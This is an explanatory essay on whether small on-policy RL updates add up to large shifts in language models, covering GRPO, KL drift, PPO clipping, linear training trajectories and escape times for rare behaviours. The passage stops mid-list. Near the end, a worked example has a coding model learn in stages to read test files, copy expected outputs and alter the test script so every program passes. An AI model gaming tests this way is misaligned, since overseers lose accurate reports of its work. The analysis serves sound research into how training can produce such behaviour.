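# Whether small on-policy updates add up to large shifts over long reinforcement learning runs

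## One small update, and two ways to measure distance

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of mostly human text. Late in training, they use reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers to a set of prompts, a scoring procedure grades them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each adjustment is small, but a long run makes thousands of them. Researchers disagree about whether such a run ends close to the starting model or can produce a quite different one, with strategies that the starting model would practically never have tried.

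A *policy* is the model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs given an input. The *base model* is the model at the start of reinforcement learning. It need not be a raw pretrained model, since developers often fine-tune on worked examples first. A *rollout* is one complete output, or one complete episode of acting in an environment, that the trainer samples from the policy and then scores. Training is *on-policy* when the rollouts come from the current policy or a very recent one.

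### How one update works

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a common method and simple enough to follow by hand. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for training a language model on mathematics questions. The trainer takes one question and samples a group of answers from the current policy. Each answer gets a reward. DeepSeekMath took its rewards from a second, learned model; in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) an automatic check supplies them, for instance 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Each answer's *advantage* is then its reward relative to the rest of the group:

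$$A=\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where *r* is the answer's own reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards in its group.

Suppose the group has eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The optimizer adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens in the two correct answers more likely and the tokens in the six wrong ones less likely. Then the trainer discards the batch, samples fresh answers from the updated policy, and repeats the process. DeepSeekMath's run used 64 answers per question and one weight update per batch.

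Because advantages are relative, rare successes have a large effect on the update. If only one of the eight answers is correct, its advantage rises to +2.65 while each failure gets −0.38. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula, in which one success among *n* rollouts has an advantage of √(n−1) and so dominates its group's gradient. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing. An answer that the policy never samples earns no reward, so its probability can change only as a side effect of training on other answers, which depend on the same weights.

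### Step size and drift

The usual measure of how far one distribution lies from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q it is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

A base model might use algebra on a certain kind of problem 10% of the time and trial and error 90% of the time. If one update moves the split to 12% and 88%, the divergence of the new policy from the old is 0.12 × ln(0.12/0.10) + 0.88 × ln(0.88/0.90), or about 0.002 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). If an update much later in the run raises algebra from 88% to 90%, the divergence for that update is also about 0.002 nats. But the divergence from the base model is then 1.76 nats, almost 900 times as much.

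*Step size* means the KL divergence between the policy after an update and the policy just before it. *Drift* means the KL divergence between the current policy and the base model, measured on a stated set of prompts. Limiting step size does not limit drift if the number of updates is unlimited.

Papers that report KL differ in which distribution they put first and in whether they give the figure per token or per rollout. The order matters because KL is not symmetric. If the policy in the example dropped algebra altogether, its divergence from the base model would be only 0.105 nats, but the base model's divergence from it would be infinite, because the base model sometimes produces outputs that the new policy gives zero probability. The divergence over a whole rollout is the expected sum of the token-level divergences, so 0.002 nats per token comes to 20 nats over an answer of ten thousand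 tokens.

### What restrains the step, and what restrains the drift

The older way to limit step size is the trust region, a zone around the current policy that an update may not leave. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) maximizes the estimated improvement while capping the average KL divergence between the old policy and the new. The cap is there because the rollouts came from the old policy, and they become a poor guide to what is good as the new policy moves away from it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested updates with no such limit on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The unlimited updates averaged −0.39, below the random policy. The trust region protects the estimate behind a single update, but it isn't designed to keep the model near its starting point,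 and it re-centres on the new policy after every update.

Schulman and colleagues proposed Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) as a substitute that needs less computation. It averaged 0.82 on the same tasks, and GRPO largely inherits its objective. PPO tracks the ratio between an action's probability under the policy in training and its probability under the policy that generated the batch, and clips that ratio to a range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. A token with a positive advantage and a starting probability of 0.10 stops contributing to the gradient once it reaches 0.12; with a negative advantage, it stops at 0.08. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the ratio starts at 1 again for each new batch. The token at 0.12 can therefore rise to 0.144 in the next batch, and higher in later ones.

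Clipping does not reliably limit how far the policy moves, even in a single step. It removes a token's gradient once the token's probability ratio has moved too far, but does nothing to bring the ratio back. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) measured ratios above 4 on almost all of their benchmark tasks, where the nominal ceiling was 1.2. They attribute this to shared weights, because gradients from other samples, or momentum left over in the optimizer, can push a token's ratio further out after its own gradient has gone to zero. The condition for this held in 25% to 45% of the cases they counted, depending on the task. They also proved that when there are three or more possible actions, the KL divergence can be unbounded even if the ratio stays inside the range, because clipping constrains only the sampled action. Their benchmarks did not include language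 models, but neither argument depends on the type of model.

The large vocabularies of language models create a further problem for the ratio test. A token that goes from a probability of 0.00001 to 0.0001 has a ratio of 10, though almost no probability has moved. A fall from 0.95 to 0.80 moves far more probability, but its ratio of 0.84 is inside the clipping range. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore replaces the ratio test with a direct measure of divergence between the policy that produced the rollouts and the policy being trained. Ordinary clipping restricts rare tokens most, which matters for rare strategies, and Lambert warns that it can keep a model from learning reasoning steps that it seldom takes. It at least slows that learning, but growth of 20% per batch still compounds. At that rate, a token would go from one in a million to one in two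 in 72 batches, provided the policy sampled it often enough for reward to act on it.

The clip has no effect in recipes that make only one update per batch. When the gradient is computed, the policy in training is still identical to the policy that generated the batch, so the ratio is exactly 1. Pu and colleagues confirmed this in their training logs, and the same applies to DeepSeekMath, which also makes a single update per batch. In these recipes, the learning rate and the other optimizer settings limit the step.

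Restraining drift takes a different device, a KL penalty to a *reference model*. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of some earlier policy, often the base model, and maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the coefficient β sets the price of distance. Since the reference stays put while the policy moves, the charge grows with accumulated distance. With β at zero, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, the objective makes no reference to the base model at all.

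The term "KL penalty" can refer to a restraint on either distance. DeepSeekMath penalized divergence from a reference model, with β set to 0.04. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a GRPO baseline with the same coefficient, but its penalty measures divergence from the policy that generated the current rollouts, so it further limits step size. The distinction is also less clear in long runs, where trainers may update the reference model during training, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) did periodically. Some recipes no longer penalize distance from a fixed reference at all. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture on 2026 recipes, lists GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 as trained without such a penalty. These recipes still restrain distance from the sampling policy, but no term in their objectives measures drift.

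### The stepping-stone argument

A *stepping stone* is an intermediate behaviour that earns reward itself and makes some rarer behaviour more likely to be sampled. The argument for large cumulative change has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Each update moves the policy only a small distance, and that distance runs from the policy just before it, not from the base model.
2. The next rollouts come from the updated policy. Behaviours that the last update made likelier therefore turn up more often, and so do whatever further behaviours tend to follow from them.
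3. For some strategies that the base model practically never produces, there is a chain of stepping stones: each one earns more reward than what the policy was doing before, and each becomes common enough to sample once its predecessor is established.
4. Nothing else halts the run before the end of the chain, such as a strong penalty on drift or an easier solution that already collects all the available reward.
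5. Therefore a long enough run can arrive at a strategy that the base model would practically never have sampled, without any single large update.

The first two premises describe how on-policy training works and leave little to dispute. The argument depends on whether the chain exists and whether it stops early. Both are empirical questions, and the answers may well differ from task to task.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that on-policy training instead stays near the base model naturally. They fine-tuned an instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter model and found that, at the same accuracy on a new task, reinforcement learning without any KL penalty caused much less drift than supervised fine-tuning, which trains on fixed answers from an outside source. They attribute this to sampling, because a policy that learns from its own rollouts can only learn from "outputs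 already given non-negligible probability by the base model".

That explanation is exactly right for the first update. By the thousandth, the rollouts come from the policy produced by the 999th update, and an output with a fair probability under that policy may have had almost none in the base model. The explanation therefore covers a long run only if the run finds a good enough solution nearby and moving further would not raise the reward. The two positions still conflict less than they seem to. The stepping-stone conclusion concerns what a long run *can* reach, while Shenfeld and colleagues describe a tendency to settle on the nearest of several good solutions. Where reward keeps rising with distance, the nearest good solution may itself be far away.

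### Three senses of "far"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "far", which people use for at least three different things.

**Changed outputs on the trained tasks** are drift as defined above, measured on the prompts used in training. Lambert shows a GRPO run on OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, with β at zero. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbs while the KL divergence from the reference rises and then fluctuates. A large divergence does not necessarily reflect an important change. If a policy comes to open every answer with a stock phrase that the base model used once in a thousand answers, its drift is at least ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, but it may solve problems exactly as before.

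Training a model on mathematics may also change how it behaves on other tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues tested for this with benchmarks unrelated to the trained task, including general knowledge, instruction following and coding. Drift on the new task predicted how much performance fell on the old ones, very closely in a small image-classification experiment (a quadratic fit with R² of 0.96) and more loosely in language models (0.71). These benchmarks detect lost skills but not new dispositions, so a model could become readier to exploit faulty tests, for example, while keeping all its scores.

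The stepping-stone argument needs training to produce **strategies that the base model would practically never sample**, which is the hardest kind of shift to establish. Such a shift implies drift, since if a strategy goes from one rollout in a billion to nine in ten, the KL divergence from the base model on those prompts is at least 18 nats. But a large divergence does not imply a new strategy, as the stock phrase shows. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled attempts at a problem is correct, is more direct evidence. Pu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated applications. The trained model solved 86.9% of the standard test tasks with one attempt at each, while the base model solved 58.9% with four. Pu and colleagues conclude that training added capability that resampling cannot reach. Four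 attempts are too few to support that conclusion. A strategy that the base model uses in 5% of its attempts is far from practically never sampled, yet it will be missing from all four about 81% of the time.

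## How steps add up: cancelling, wandering or pointing the same way

A limit on step size doesn't by itself determine how far a policy moves over a long run, because the total also depends on the direction of the steps. If the steps cancel out, the policy stays near its base model. If their directions are random, it drifts away slowly, and if they all point the same way, it moves much further in the same number of steps.

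### Adding small steps

For a small update, KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. If an update changes the weights θ by an amount δ, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\theta+\delta}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta$$

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which converts a change in the weights into a change in the output distribution. A change of weights that leaves the outputs alone has no length in this metric. There is no first-order term because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the two policies are identical. An update of ε nats therefore has a length of √(2ε), and successive updates add as vectors. For *n* updates of equal size,

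$$D_n\approx \tfrac12\Big\|\sum_i\delta_i\Big\|^2 = n\varepsilon\,\big[1+(n-1)\,\bar c\,\big]$$

where $\bar c$ is the average cosine of the angle between pairs of updates. If the directions are independent, the average cosine is about zero and the drift is *n*ε. If all the updates point the same way, the cosine is 1 and the drift is *n*²ε. If they cancel, the drift is close to zero however many there are.

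If 2,000 updates of 0.0001 nats each point in independent directions, they produce a total shift of 0.2 nats. If they all point the same way, the shift is 400 nats. Even an average cosine of 0.01, which means a typical pair of updates is 89.4 degrees apart, gives 4.2 nats, 21 times the shift from independent directions.

The quadratic formula holds only while the change at each individual choice stays small. A divergence of 400 nats can meet that condition if it is spread over ten thousand tokens, because that is only 0.04 nats per token. But 400 nats on a single choice is impossible. Going from even odds to certainty on one option produces a divergence of 0.69 nats, and going to certainty on an option that started at one in a million produces 13.8. For a single choice, aligned steps of 0.0001 nats reach 1 nat after about 100 updates, and the formula becomes unreliable around that point.

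### What a step limit guarantees

Limiting the size of each step also limits the total shift, but within a few hundred steps this limit can become too loose to be informative. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any one set of outputs, and it runs from 0 to 1. By Pinsker's inequality, it is at most √(KL/2). A step of 0.0001 nats therefore has a total variation distance of at most 0.0071, so it can raise the probability of any behaviour by at most 0.71 percentage points. Total variation also obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance after *n* steps is at most the sum of the distances covered by each step. A behaviour that the base model never produces could have a probability of at most 7% after ten such steps and at most 71% after a hundred. After about 141 steps the bound reaches 1, the largest possible distance, and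 no longer rules out any policy.

A run whose steps all point the same way could replace all of a policy's outputs in a few hundred small steps. If each distribution is a point whose coordinates are twice the square roots of its probabilities, all distributions lie on a sphere of radius 2, and length in the Fisher metric is distance along its surface. Two policies with no outputs in common are a quarter of a circle apart, a distance of π. A step of 0.0001 nats has a length of about 0.0141, so about 222 steps along the shortest path would cover that distance. The combined length of 2,000 such steps is about nine times as great.

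These figures are based on a divergence of 0.0001 nats over a whole rollout. If that is instead the divergence per token and answers run to ten thousand tokens, each update moves the policy by 1 nat per rollout, and by the second update the guarantee no longer limits how far the policy could have shifted.

### Repeating an idealised update

The step-adding formula gives distances but doesn't say which behaviours grow. A simple model of the update does. Suppose that each update picks the policy with the best balance between expected advantage and distance from the policy just before it:

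$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[A_t]-\frac1\eta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

Here η is a learning rate. Setting the derivative to zero, with the condition that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta A_t(y)}$$

Each update multiplies the previous policy by an exponential. When exponentials multiply, their exponents add, so after *T* updates

$$\pi_T(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,\exp\Big(\eta\sum_{t<T}A_t(y)\Big)$$

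The base model π₀ is a fixed factor, while the sum in the exponent can keep growing. When there are two strategies to choose between, each update raises the log-odds of the better one by η times the difference in their advantages. With η = 0.01 and a constant difference of 1, the log-odds rise by 0.01 per update. If the better strategy starts with a probability of one in a million, its log-odds start at −13.8, so it reaches even odds after about 1,380 updates.

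| Updates | Probability of the strategy | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 461 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0004 |
| 921 | 1% | 0.08 |
| 1,382 | 50% | 6.2 |
| 1,842 | 99% | 13.6 |

For most of this run, the large final shift would be hard to predict from either the step size or the drift. Halfway to even odds, the strategy is a thousand times more likely than at the start, but the policy has drifted only 0.006 nats from the base model. The divergences of all 1,382 individual steps add up to just 0.0025 nats, yet the policy ends 6.2 nats from where it started because every step pushes it in the same direction. If the difference in advantage were +1 or −1 at random, the net change in log-odds would typically grow with the square root of the number of updates, and a typical run would need about 1.9 million updates to move the log-odds as far.

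The model overstates how quickly rare strategies grow, because it reweights every possible output whether or not the trainer has sampled it. A real trainer would hardly ever sample a one-in-a-million strategy, so the strategy's growth would start far more slowly. A constant advantage is also unrealistic under GRPO, where the advantage disappears once every answer in a group succeeds.

### Do real runs move in a straight line?

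Researchers have to follow a run from checkpoint to checkpoint to see how its steps add up in practice. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied PPO's clipping, did this for RLVR in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*. They fitted a straight line to each weight's value over training and recorded R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

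Wang and colleagues measured outputs in a similar way. The base model wrote 64 solutions to each question from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school mathematics competition. At each checkpoint, they calculated the probability that the policy gave to every token in those same solutions. They then fitted a line to the logarithm of each token's probability across checkpoints.

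The 13 settings are 12 reinforcement learning runs and one supervised baseline. The reinforcement learning runs cover seven models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, three algorithms, and both mathematics and instruction-following data. The training recipe had no KL penalty, so the path's shape does not come from a pull towards a reference model.

| | Median R², weights | Weights above 0.7 | Median R², token log-probabilities | Tokens above 0.7 |
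|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 RLVR runs (range) | 0.73–0.87 | 70–82% | 0.73–0.84 | 60–74% |
| Supervised baseline | 0.43 | 26% | 0.34 | 21% |

The tokens whose probabilities changed most also tended to change most steadily. "Wait" and "but" became steadily more likely, "earlier" and "alternatively" became less likely, and the probabilities of digits inside calculations hardly changed.

The supervised comparison is weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues say it uses the same base model, but their results table lists a different 1.5-billion-parameter model, a different dataset and a learning rate a thousand times higher. A random walk with no preferred direction is a better benchmark for the R² values. A line fitted to such a walk has an R² of about 0.44 on average, because each position includes all the earlier steps. The supervised run's R² of 0.43 is therefore about what a random walk would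 produce. The reinforcement learning runs are well above that, which is good evidence that their updates share a direction.

Wang and colleagues tested three simple explanations for the straightness and rejected them all.

- **Small updates.** Any path looks straight over a short enough distance. But weights that changed by more than 5% still had an average R² above 0.7. A tenfold increase in the learning rate cut accuracy on AIME 2024 from 0.42 to 0.32 and left the paths just as straight.
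- **The optimizer.** AdamW, the usual optimizer, averages recent gradients and so might smooth the path. Plain gradient descent without momentum gave a median R² of 0.81.
- **Earlier fine-tuning.** Supervised training before reinforcement learning might leave a model in an unusually flat region. A run straight from a raw pretrained 8-billion-parameter model had the highest median of all, 0.87.

They attribute this to noise in the advantages. A correct step in an answer that later goes wrong gets a negative advantage, and a mistake in an answer that later recovers gets a positive one. Over many batches, these errors average out for common patterns and a consistent signal accumulates, but the noise still hides the signal for rare patterns. The policy therefore keeps moving along the few directions that correspond to frequent success.

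Making the reward less noisy would directly test whether noise straightens the path, but Wang and colleagues found this too expensive. Instead, they added noise to supervised training by randomly reversing the sign of the loss on some tokens. The median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58, then fell as they added more noise. The rise closed about half of the gap to the least linear reinforcement learning run, so noise probably explains some of the straightness but not all of it.

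### A shared direction hidden in noisy steps

Wang and colleagues report that single gradients in these runs have a correlation below 0.03 with the dominant direction of the run, but steps this weakly aligned can still produce a straight path. Suppose every step has a cosine of 0.03 with one fixed direction and is otherwise random. Over 2,000 steps, the movement along that direction adds up to 60 step lengths, because it grows in proportion to the number of steps. The random part adds up to about 45, because it grows only with the square root of that number. The movement along the fixed direction overtakes the random part after about 1,100 steps.

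With steps of 0.0001 nats, the drift after 2,000 steps would be 0.56 nats. That is almost three times the 0.2 nats for independent steps, but far below the 400 nats for steps that all point the same way. A run ten times as long would drift 38 nats, 68 times as far, if the shared direction stayed the same and the quadratic formula still applied. This is only an illustration, because 0.03 is an upper limit and describes raw gradients, not finished optimizer steps measured in the Fisher metric. It does suggest that short runs can look much like wandering, while the effect of alignment becomes more visible in longer runs.

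### What the theorem proves

Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards, leaving out clipping and any KL penalty. Let *p* be the current success rate, and let *v* be the average gradient of log-probability over the base model's successful rollouts. Moving the weights along *v* makes those successes more likely. The theorem states that the GRPO gradient *g* satisfies

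$$\Big\|\,g-\sqrt{\tfrac{p}{1-p}}\;v\,\Big\|\;\le\; a\,\|\delta\|+b\,\|\delta\|^2$$

where δ is the total change in the weights since the start. The coefficients *a* and *b* depend on the success rate, on how much the gradients of successful rollouts differ from each other, and on how quickly gradients change as the weights move. The factor in front of *v* stays between 0.5 and 2 for success rates between 20% and 80%. Near the start, then, each update points approximately along *v* and has a fairly stable size.

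This depends on the lazy training assumption, which is that the gradient of each rollout's log-probability hardly changes within some neighbourhood of the starting weights. The theorem shows that the path is straight while the model stays near its start, but not that the model will stay there, and its error bound grows with distance. The proof also treats each rollout's probability as the base probability plus a small correction. A strategy that rises from a probability of one in a million to one in two has grown 500,000-fold, which is far too much to count as a small correction. Wang and colleagues accept that the assumption may fail in extremely long runs.

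### One direction per weight matrix

Singular value decomposition splits the total change in a weight matrix into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by size, and a rank-1 approximation keeps only the largest. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) rescaled this rank-1 part to the size of the full change and added only that to the base model. The resulting model recovered, on average, over 99% of the fully trained model's reasoning performance. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning or distillation needed many more patterns. Early in training, the rank-1 version did slightly worse than the full model, and Cai and colleagues suspect that this is because updates are scattered at first and only later align in a common direction.

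*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) similarly found that the leading directions align more strongly as training goes on. It interprets this as a sign that RLVR mainly improves sampling efficiency, meaning that the model finds good answers in fewer attempts.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues turned this regularity into a forecasting method in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (May 2026). For each weight matrix, they stacked the changes at successive training steps and extracted the one direction that best describes the whole path. They measured how far the weights had moved along that direction at each step. This distance grew almost linearly over training, with an R² above 0.98 for most matrices in a 500-step run.

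That fit is less impressive than it sounds, because a walk of independent steps in a space with very many dimensions would produce nearly the same result. The overlap between the walk's positions at two times is proportional to the earlier time, and the largest component of that pattern rises over the run like the first quarter of a sine wave. A straight line fits that curve with an R² of 0.96. The component would also hold about 84% of the variance in the first five components, close to the 81% in the matrix that Wei and colleagues present as representative.

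Wei and colleagues' forecasts are stronger evidence. They took the first 15% to 20% of a run, extended the line to the final step and tested the resulting model on MATH, a set of competition problems. The extrapolated models kept improving and roughly matched the trained ones, whereas moving further along a random direction should not make a model better at mathematics.

| Model | Base | Full run | Extrapolated from the first 15–20% |
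|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 88.5% | 87.4% |

On this task, then, the first 75 to 100 steps already contain the direction that produces most of the later gain.

In *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) used the first ten checkpoints of each run to predict the rank-1 parts of the next five. R² was below zero for more than half of the parameter updates, which means the forecast was worse than always predicting the average of the true values. They conclude that a curve would describe the path better than a straight line, and they train a small predictor to fit one.

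The two results are partly compatible. Chen and colleagues extracted the leading pattern afresh at each checkpoint, so it could rotate, while Wei and colleagues fixed one direction per matrix. Predicting later checkpoints is also much harder than fitting data already seen, especially for weights that barely move in the period being predicted. When Wei and colleagues tried curved forecasts, a polynomial reduced accuracy to almost nothing within a few hundred steps, and a neural network did about as well as a straight line. The overall trend of a run seems predictable even though the paths of many individual weights are not.

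### Large changes at a few tokens

A straight path through weight space can change the outputs unevenly. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models before and after RLVR. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two next-token distributions at every position in the trained models' answers to AIME 2024 questions. This divergence is a symmetric measure related to KL and cannot exceed 0.69 nats.

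In a model trained with the SimpleRL recipe, more than 98% of positions had near-zero divergence. DAPO, a recipe with a looser upper clip and no KL penalty, still left more than 83% of positions almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model changed many more positions. In a separate 7-billion-parameter DAPO run, divergence increased throughout training and grew fastest at the positions where it was already largest.

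The few changed positions account for most of the improvement. Meng and colleagues had one model write an answer and let the other choose the token wherever the two models' distributions differed substantially.

| Recipe | Who writes | Tokens changed by the other model, per answer | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base model | 38 | 8% → above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Trained model | 29 | 26% → below 8.3% |
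| DAPO | Base model | 280 | 8% → above 44% |
| DAPO | Trained model | 173 | 45% → below 8.5% |

If 98% of the tokens in a ten-thousand-token answer stayed the same, the other 200 would account for all 400 nats in the earlier calculation. That is an average of 2 nats each, which is too large for the quadratic formula to work. A low average per token can therefore occur alongside large changes at the tokens where an answer takes one route or another.

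Training mostly promoted tokens that the base model already ranked highly. At the positions that changed most, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. About 5% of these most likely tokens had a base probability below 1% under DAPO, compared with almost none under SimpleRL.

Meng and colleagues see this as refinement of an existing set of options. That is well supported for single tokens, but the evidence is weaker for whole strategies, because many likely choices in a row can make an unlikely sequence. If the base model had a 0.3 probability of matching the trained model at each of 38 choices, it would match all 38 about once in 10²⁰ attempts. The strategy itself need not be that rare, since other wordings may express the same idea and not every choice is essential. The base model solves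 8% of these problems unaided. The unlikely tokens may also have an effect out of proportion to their number. If the 5% rate applied to the 280 substitutions in the DAPO experiment, each answer would include about 14 tokens to which the base model gave less than a 1% chance.

### Amplification or discovery?

Updates that point the same way add up faster than any others, so limiting the size of each step protects against a large total shift even less than it would if the updates wandered. But if the direction is set within the first hundred steps, the policy is probably doing more of something it could already do.

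Wang and colleagues take the second view, arguing that current RLVR amplifies reasoning patterns established early in training and does not search for new ones. Their theorem gives a reason to expect this. The direction *v* is an average over the base model's own successes, so a strategy responsible for one success in a million contributes about a millionth of *v*.

Their measurements only partly support that conclusion. A straight line in log-probability means exponential growth in probability, as in the idealised update that takes a strategy from one in a million to even odds, so a straight path can end a long way from the base model. The output measurements also use only solutions that the base model wrote, 64 per question. A strategy that the base model practically never uses would be missing from that sample, and the measurements would not detect its growth.

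A straight path is better evidence against stepping stones, meaning strategies that become worth trying only after an earlier one is established. Early gradients push little or not at all towards the later strategies, so a run that learns them in sequence should change direction along the way. A run that stays straight throughout has probably found one good direction and followed it.

An R² threshold of 0.7 is too low to rule out such a turn. If half of the weights move steadily until the midpoint of a run and then stop, while the other half stay still until the midpoint and then move steadily, the run turns through a right angle, but every weight has an R² of exactly 0.8.

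Forecasts are a better test, because a line drawn from the first half of that run would miss everything in the second. Wei and colleagues' forecasts succeeded, so a major turn is unlikely within 500 steps of training on MATH. Further out, their forecasts become unstable, although the best ones for the 1.5-billion-parameter model still held up at step 1,000. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a line fitted to the first 125 steps gave 84.9% at step 400 but 50.9% at step 1,000, which is below the base model's 64.0%. This could mean that a real run would have turned by then, or that a small error in the estimated direction grew with distance. Training had levelled off by step 500 and stopped there, so there is no later checkpoint to compare with the forecast.

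Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in another model. When they extended a line through the base model and step 300, accuracy peaked at about step 900 and then fell. They attribute the fall to estimation error and correct for it by alternating 20 ordinary training steps with 100 extrapolated ones. With this schedule, the model needed only 180 ordinary steps to reach an accuracy on AIME 2024 that otherwise took 1,100. The method re-estimates the direction in every cycle, so it would also work on a path that curves gradually.

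The researchers saw the clearest departure from a straight line late in training, near entropy collapse, when a policy's outputs lose most of their variety. They can't tell whether the collapse caused the departure or resulted from it. Either way, the departure looks more like a failure of training than a move towards a new strategy. They also expect a run whose training problems change over time to follow several straight segments, one for each stage, but they did not test this.

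All of this evidence comes from runs of roughly 500 to 1,200 steps, mostly on mathematics problems that the base model could already sometimes solve. In such runs, a policy can improve without changing direction much. A more informative experiment would run much longer, use tasks that the model can solve only after learning something else, and compare the policy's direction of movement across successive stretches of several hundred steps.

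## How intermediate behaviours open a path to rare strategies

The idealised update raised a strategy's probability from one in a million to 50% in about 1,400 updates, but a real trainer can reinforce only what the policy samples. If each update uses 768 rollouts, the policy samples a one-in-a-million strategy about once every 1,300 updates, and a run of 1,000 updates has a 46% chance of never sampling it. Even if the strategy is sampled, its probability grows very slowly at first.

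### How long a rare behaviour takes to grow

A softmax policy gives each action a score, called a logit, and takes each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) write the plain policy-gradient update for a single choice as

$$\theta(a)\leftarrow\theta(a)+\eta\,\pi(a)\,\big[r(a)-\bar r\,\big]$$

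where η is the learning rate and $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. The factor π(a) is there because an action contributes to the gradient only as often as the policy takes it.

Suppose there are two actions, and the better one has probability *p* and earns Δ more than the other. Its advantage is (1−p)Δ, and the worse action's is −pΔ. Multiplying each by its action's probability shows that the better logit rises by ηΔp(1−p) while the worse one falls by the same amount. The log-odds therefore rise by 2ηΔp(1−p) per update. Since *p* changes by p(1−p) for each unit of log-odds,

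$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2\eta\Delta\,p^2(1-p)^2\approx 2\eta\Delta\,p^2 \quad\text{for small } p$$

Integrating from a small starting probability p₀ gives the escape time, the number of updates before the better action becomes common:

$$T\approx\frac{1}{2\,\eta\,\Delta\,p_0}$$

With a learning rate of 0.01 and a reward gap of 1, a one-in-a-million action needs 50 million updates. The idealised update was much faster because it raised the log-odds by 0.01 every time, however rare the action was.

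For most of those 50 million updates, little seems to change. The action's probability follows p₀/(1−t/T), so after 90% of the updates it is only ten times as likely as at the start. Its probability then rises from one in ten thousand to even odds in the last 1% of updates.

GRPO speeds this up because it gives a lone success among *n* rollouts an advantage of √(n−1). Groups of 16 multiply the early growth rate by about 3.9 and shorten the wait to roughly 13 million updates, but the growth rate is still proportional to the action's probability.

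A third action can slow the shift to the best one. Mei and colleagues give an example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The action worth 0.9 starts five times as common as the best one, so its probability grows faster and it comes to dominate the policy. The best action is then rare and has an advantage of only about 0.1. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) reports that escaping this state takes more than 7,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.4. If the two good actions swap starting probabilities, the policy converges quickly.

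Mei and Osband propose a different update that suppresses the contributions of rare, worse-than-average actions, which otherwise make the dominant action look better than it is. They prove a bound on the escape time that grows logarithmically with the initial ratio of the dominant action's probability to the best action's. But the bound is also inversely proportional to the total probability of the non-dominant actions. With only two actions, the modified update is almost the same as the plain one while the better action is rare, so the wait would still be about 50 million updates.

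### A chain of three behaviours

Consider a model being trained on coding tasks. It can open the test file before writing any code, then copy the expected outputs into its program, and then alter the test script so that every program passes. The base model opens the file in 1% of rollouts, copies the outputs in 1% of those, and alters the script in 1% of the rollouts where it copies them. It therefore alters the script in one rollout in a million.

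If each behaviour adds 1 to the reward, the policy can learn them one at a time. Opening the file starts at 1%, so its escape time is 1/(2 × 0.01 × 1 × 0.01), or 5,000 updates. Once nearly every rollout opens the file, copying happens in 1% of rollouts and takes another 5,000 updates to learn. Altering the script then takes 5,000 more. The chain takes about 15,000 updates in total, or about 16,000 without the small-*p* approximation. Even if the three behaviours shared a total reward of 1, it would take only 45,000. The chain is much faster than the direct route because its total time is the sum of three short waits, whereas the direct route has to start from the product of the three probabilities.

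This calculation makes several assumptions:

- The gradients are exact, without sampling noise.
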